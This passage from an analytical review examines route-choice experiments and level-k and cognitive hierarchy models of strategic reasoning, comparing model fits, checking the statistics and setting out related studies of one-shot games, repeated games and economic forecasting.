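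Six days out of 16 is weak evidence of strategic reasoning. If people simply left the slowest route and picked one of the other two at random, the second-fastest would gain more than the fastest on about eight days. The pattern shows that people did not strongly favour the previous day's fastest route, but it doesn't show that they avoided it. The interviews mentioned earlier are more direct evidence, since over a third of participants described strategic reasoning.

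### Fitting one, two and three groups

Shen and colleagues fitted the cost-seeking version of their model with one group (all 0-step players), two groups (0-step and 1-step) and three groups (0-step, 1-step and 2-step). To limit the number of parameters, they assumed that nobody has inertia and that players judge others' sensitivity correctly, so γ̂ = γ. For the first 9 days, the first 16 and all 25, they simulated traffic from the start and chose the parameters that brought the simulated numbers on each route closest to the real ones.

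The next table compares the fits by log-likelihood (closer to zero is better). The best attainable value comes from using each day's actual shares as the forecast. The equal-shares row is a new calculation that assumes everyone is equally likely to take each route. The test statistics are about twice the improvement in log-likelihood over the one-group model.

| | 9 days | 16 days | 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
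| Equal shares every day | −2,649.9 | −4,710.8 | −7,360.7 |
| One group | −2,646.2 | −4,706.1 | −7,356.0 |
| Two groups | −2,631.3 | −4,693.8 | −7,344.3 |
| Three groups | −2,618.8 | −4,680.2 | −7,334.4 |
| Best attainable | −2,604.0 | −4,652.6 | −7,297.7 |
| Test statistic, two groups | 29.8 | 24.5 | 23.3 |
| Test statistic, three groups | 54.8 | 51.7 | 43.0 |
| Share of the gap closed by two groups | 35% | 23% | 20% |
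| Share of the gap closed by three groups | 65% | 48% | 37% |

The gap in the last two rows is the difference between the one-group model's value and the best attainable value. Shen and colleagues report 52.8 for the three-group statistic at 9 days, but their log-likelihoods give 54.8.

The model without prediction fits the data barely better than assuming equal shares, because its simulated traffic soon stops changing from day to day. With two groups, the simulation produces swings like those in the data, and with three it follows the data more closely from day 1 to day 16. All the improvements are well beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance.

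The percentages also understate how well the models do. Even if everyone chose independently with known probabilities, the actual shares would differ from those probabilities by chance. No model could predict this difference, which adds about one point a day to the gap. Without it, three groups close roughly 83% of the gap over 9 days, 69% over 16 and 65% over 25.

### Weak points in the fit

The test statistics are less reliable than they look. The test assumes parameters that maximise the likelihood, but Shen and colleagues chose theirs to minimise the error in traffic. It also treats all the choices as independent, although the same 268 people chose every day. In the models with two or three groups, Shen and colleagues set each group's initial split across the routes to fit day 1 well, but didn't count these splits as extra parameters. The statistics are so large that prediction may well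 improve the fit anyway, but the printed p-values (as small as one in a trillion) are too precise.

The estimated shares are a bigger problem:

| Fit | γ | 0-step | 1-step | 2-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 9 days | 0.708 | 88% | 12% | – |
| Two groups, 16 days | 0.570 | 94% | 6% | – |
| Two groups, 25 days | 0.566 | 90% | 10% | – |
| Three groups, 9 days | 0.522 | 37% | 23% | 40% |
| Three groups, 16 days | 0.508 | 31% | 5% | 64% |
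| Three groups, 25 days | 0.492 | 31% | 5% | 64% |

If the model allows only one step of prediction, it classifies about nine in ten people as not predicting at all. If it allows two steps, it classifies about two thirds as predicting, and over the longer periods nearly all of those are 2-step players. Neither result is a reliable count of real people.

The model makes the shares hard to estimate. As an earlier section showed, in the cost-seeking version with γ̂ = γ, the shares affect total traffic only on days when the simulation leaves some group with nobody on a route. Adding a second or third kind of response can improve the fit, but the data contain little information about how many people respond in that way.

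The fitted sensitivities of the models with prediction also conflict with how the experiment ended, which was with traffic close to user equilibrium. By the stability condition of the earlier section, user equilibrium on this network is stable only if γ is below about 0.45. This threshold is a new calculation from the link data and assumes that every group uses every route. The one-group fit, with γ = 0.358, is below the threshold, but every fit with prediction is above it. The models with prediction can reproduce the early swings partly because their traffic does not settle at user equilibrium.

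After day 16 the fit gets much worse. Shen and colleagues suggest, based partly on conversations with participants, that people had found the fastest route impossible to predict and started choosing at random. The log-likelihoods support this. Over the last nine days, even a forecast using the actual shares would have beaten a forecast of equal shares by only about 5 log-likelihood points, less than the roughly 9 expected if 268 people chose at random. The three-group model did about 4 points worse than equal shares then.

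This also makes it hard to tell whether participants reached equilibrium. User equilibrium on this network is an equal split, so participants who had learned to balance the routes would produce the same traffic as participants who had given up and were choosing at random. Random choice would be easy to distinguish from equilibrium on a network with unequal equilibrium shares.

Shen and colleagues do not report testing the model on days excluded from the fitting. The nearest substitute is the last nine days, because adding them to the 16-day fit hardly changes the parameters. The model's predictions for those days are therefore in effect forecasts, and they are poor.

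### Could something else explain the swings?

To address the objection that any model with more parameters would fit better, Shen and colleagues also fitted a model with three classes of traveller who differ in sensitivity but do not predict what others will do. Its traffic looked much like that of the one-group model, without the observed swings.

This check is useful but easy to pass. If the three classes all follow the cost-seeking rule and each uses every route, together they move traffic exactly as a single group with a higher γ would. The result is evidence against differences in sensitivity as the explanation, but not against the possibility that some people switch at random or habitually do the opposite of what the previous day's times suggest.

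When Ye and colleagues simulated the whole experiment, none of five conventional models reproduced the swings. The same models did reasonably well when they only had to predict each day's traffic from the actual traffic the day before. The best model was within 10 travellers of the actual number on a route 72% of the time, and within 20 travellers 94% of the time. Part of the models' failure in the long simulation therefore comes from errors that build up. A next-day comparison would be a useful further test of the models in which travellers predict others' choices.

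On 17 of 25 days, travellers moved on balance towards routes that had been faster the day before, as conventional models predict.

In an experiment that Reinhard Selten and colleagues published in 2007, participants chose between two routes for 200 rounds. Shen and colleagues point to a "contrary" response that Selten's team identified, in which people sometimes leave a route after a good result because they expect it to attract others. Shen and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Liu and colleagues that documented similar predictions.

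Meneguzzer (2019) found in *Contrarians do better* that participants who responded to traffic information in a contrary way did better than others in a simulated commuting experiment. This is what we would expect if most people choose whatever was fastest yesterday, since the contrarians then avoid the crowd.

But a contrarian need not predict anything. Someone who has noticed that yesterday's fastest road is often slow today can avoid it as a rule of thumb. With two roads, this person makes the same choices as a 1-step player who always expects a large reaction. After a very uneven day, though, a 1-step player who expects only a few people to leave the crowded road might stay away from it, while the contrarian would go there anyway. An experiment could create such days to distinguish the two.

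Other researchers explain route choice by habit and by the appeal of particular routes. In *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023) had 312 students choose routes repeatedly in groups of 16 or 24. The eight scenarios had two or three routes each, and most groups played between 75 and 110 rounds. Average traffic was close to user equilibrium in every scenario, but traffic kept fluctuating from round to round.

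Qi and colleagues attribute the way people switched routes to two features of each route. Some routes are harder to leave than others once people are on them (route-dependent inertia), and some are more attractive than their travel times justify (route-dependent preference). A noisy choice model with these two features, and no layers of reasoning about other people, reproduces the average traffic and switching rates and also fits data from another experiment.

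This first model converges steadily to one equilibrium, so it does not explain the lasting fluctuations. A companion paper, *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023), turns the same idea into a random process to account for them. Much of the fluctuation may need no explanation beyond random choice. With 16 travellers on two identical roads, the number on one road had a standard deviation of 1.77, compared with the 2 expected if each traveller had tossed a coin.

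The early swings among the 268 participants were too large to be explained by random choice. Over the first nine days, the actual shares fit the choices better than equal shares by about 46 log-likelihood points, whereas random choice would produce a gap of 9. Attraction to particular routes also explains the swings poorly, since Ye and colleagues looked for a preference among the three routes and found no clear sign of one. For the first two weeks or so, anticipation is a better explanation than either, although a contrary habit remains possible.

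We shouldn't expect parameters fitted to one network to apply to others. *Day-to-day route choice in networks with different sets for choice* (2021) calibrates three conventional models on several experimental networks and finds that the same model needs different adjustment parameters on different networks. Participants also tended to leave a route after a slow trip, the opposite of contrary behaviour.

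### Noise and limited depth in one-shot games

Games played once provide a more careful comparison of the theories. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five models on ten combined sets of experimental results, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. Two of the models, level-k and the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, limit how many steps players reason. Two others, logit quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection, make the chance of a mistake depend on how much payoff it would lose. The fifth, quantal level-k, does both.

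Each model was judged by how well it predicted choices in games that had not been used to estimate its parameters. The games were divided at random into ten parts. The parameters were estimated on nine parts, and the model was then used to calculate the probability of the observed choices in the tenth. This was repeated until every part had served as the test, and the whole procedure was repeated with nine more random divisions.

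Quantal level-k performed best on the combined data, followed by level-k and cognitive hierarchy, which were almost equal, and then the two models that have only noise. On the separate data sets, neither limited depth nor noise was consistently better. Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that limited depth and noise are different features of behaviour and that a good model needs both.

On the combined data, the cognitive hierarchy model made the test choices about 10⁹⁰ times as probable as random choice did. Quantal level-k, which combines noise with limited depth of reasoning, made them about 10¹⁰⁹ times as probable, improving on the cognitive hierarchy model by a factor of roughly 10¹⁹. These ratios are large because they multiply over about 1,400 choices in each test part. For a typical single choice, quantal level-k gives only about 3% more probability than the cognitive hierarchy model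 and about 20% more than random choice.

Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried 28 variations on quantal level-k. A noisy cognitive hierarchy model with two parameters, the average level τ and one sensitivity parameter, predicted better than the original quantal level-k, which has five. They recommend this model and suggest starting with τ = 1.12, a value that puts a third of players at level 0. For the cognitive hierarchy model without noise, they estimate in their main analysis that τ lies between 0.70 and 0.76 with more than 99% probability. That is about half the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggest.

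In quantal level-k, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the sensitivity of level 1 players at 0.16, but level 2 players seemed to believe it was 0.05. Taken literally, this is severe under-prediction. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that it instead reflects a belief that some opponents are at level 0. The simpler models that directly include such a belief do well without any misjudgement.

Their results also show why it matters that the route experiment had no held-out test. Within a data set, the models ranked the same on the data used for fitting as on new data only 45% of the time. One model with eight parameters ranked fifth on the fitted data and fourteenth on the new data. The route model has fewer parameters, but Shen and colleagues tested it on a single sequence of 26 days.

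Shen and colleagues also fitted only the cost-seeking version. The logit version combines limited depth with noisy choice, and the one-shot results suggest it would be the better candidate. It might also fit the last nine days better if its sensitivity could fall over time.

Some evidence suggests that the combination also works in repeated play. *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning* (Xu, Cheng and Chen, 2023) reanalysed a laboratory game with 38 players and 49 rounds. In each round, players picked a whole number from 1 to 99, and the lowest number picked by only one person won. The paper treated every seven rounds as a "week" and compared the chosen numbers with the predictions of equilibrium and of a noisy cognitive hierarchy model.

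A standard test rejected equilibrium in all seven weeks. At the 5% significance level, it rejected the noisy cognitive hierarchy model only in the first two. Measured by the distance between predicted and actual choices, equilibrium fit better in those two weeks and the cognitive hierarchy model fit better in the other five. Xu and colleagues improved the fit further by estimating the share of players at each level instead of assuming a Poisson distribution. But the parameters change every week. The average level, taken from a larger version of the game run by the Swedish state lottery, rises from 1.8 in the first week to more than 6 in the last two. Level 0 players choose at random in every week, so these are separate one-shot models and do not test a model in which players respond to the previous round.

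### Asking people what they expect

Choices alone often cannot show how someone reasoned. Gill and Rosokha (2026) therefore combine choices with reported beliefs in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*. They had 394 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Before each game, students chose one of ten complete strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many others would choose each strategy and were paid more for accurate estimates.

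Gill and Rosokha used a level-k model in which level 0 picks one of the ten strategies at random. They counted a student as matching the model if the student's beliefs and strategy each lost no more than about 11% or 12% of the possible payoff compared with the model's prediction.

Beliefs matter because people at different levels can make the same choice. Two students both chose to defect in every round. One was certain that everyone else would do the same, which fits level 2. The other thought that half would always defect and half would punish each defection twice, which fits neither level 1 nor level 2. Someone at level 1, who thought all ten strategies equally likely, could also have chosen to defect in every round.

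| Beliefs and strategy fit | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Even with reported beliefs, a single level fits only 35% to 40% of students. Gill and Rosokha chose the tolerance for error that maximized this figure, though their main conclusions hold for other tolerances. Among students who fit only one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2.

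The shift towards level 2 between the first and last games is harder to interpret, because it could reflect experience rather than the deeper reasoning that Gill and Rosokha infer. By the last game students had met 24 partners, and someone who had often seen partners defect could expect more defection without reasoning about how others think. The forecasting experiments in the previous section avoid this problem by announcing a change that nobody has experienced yet.

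Gill and Rosokha's levels also start from random choice instead of the last round, so they do not correspond to the steps in Shen and colleagues' model.

### Steps along a chain of causes

Some estimates of how many steps people think ahead concern chains of cause and effect rather than other people's reasoning. Mei and Wu (2024), in *Thinking about the Economy, Deep or Shallow?*, asked households in the United States whether events such as an oil shock or a change in interest rates would make inflation, unemployment and other quantities rise or fall over the next 12 months. Fewer people gave correct answers about effects further along the causal chain. They estimate from this decline that people think through about 2.6 steps on average.

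Each step is one link in a chain of effects. When firms' costs rise, the first link is higher prices, the second is the central bank raising interest rates in response, and the third is households spending less. Mei and Wu assume that 61% of the people who understand one link go on to the next, so 39% stop at the first link and people understand 1/(1 − 0.61) = 2.6 links on average.

Someone can follow several of these links without considering what anyone else believes. A driver who understands that an accident closes a lane, which slows the road, which makes people late, has followed three links and could still be a 0-step player. In Mei and Wu's simplest setting, beliefs about others don't affect the outcome people are trying to forecast, so a level-k player at any level would forecast it perfectly, but a shallow thinker would not. We therefore can't compare the 2.6 with the average level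 τ in one-shot games, or use it to decide how many steps a traffic model should include.
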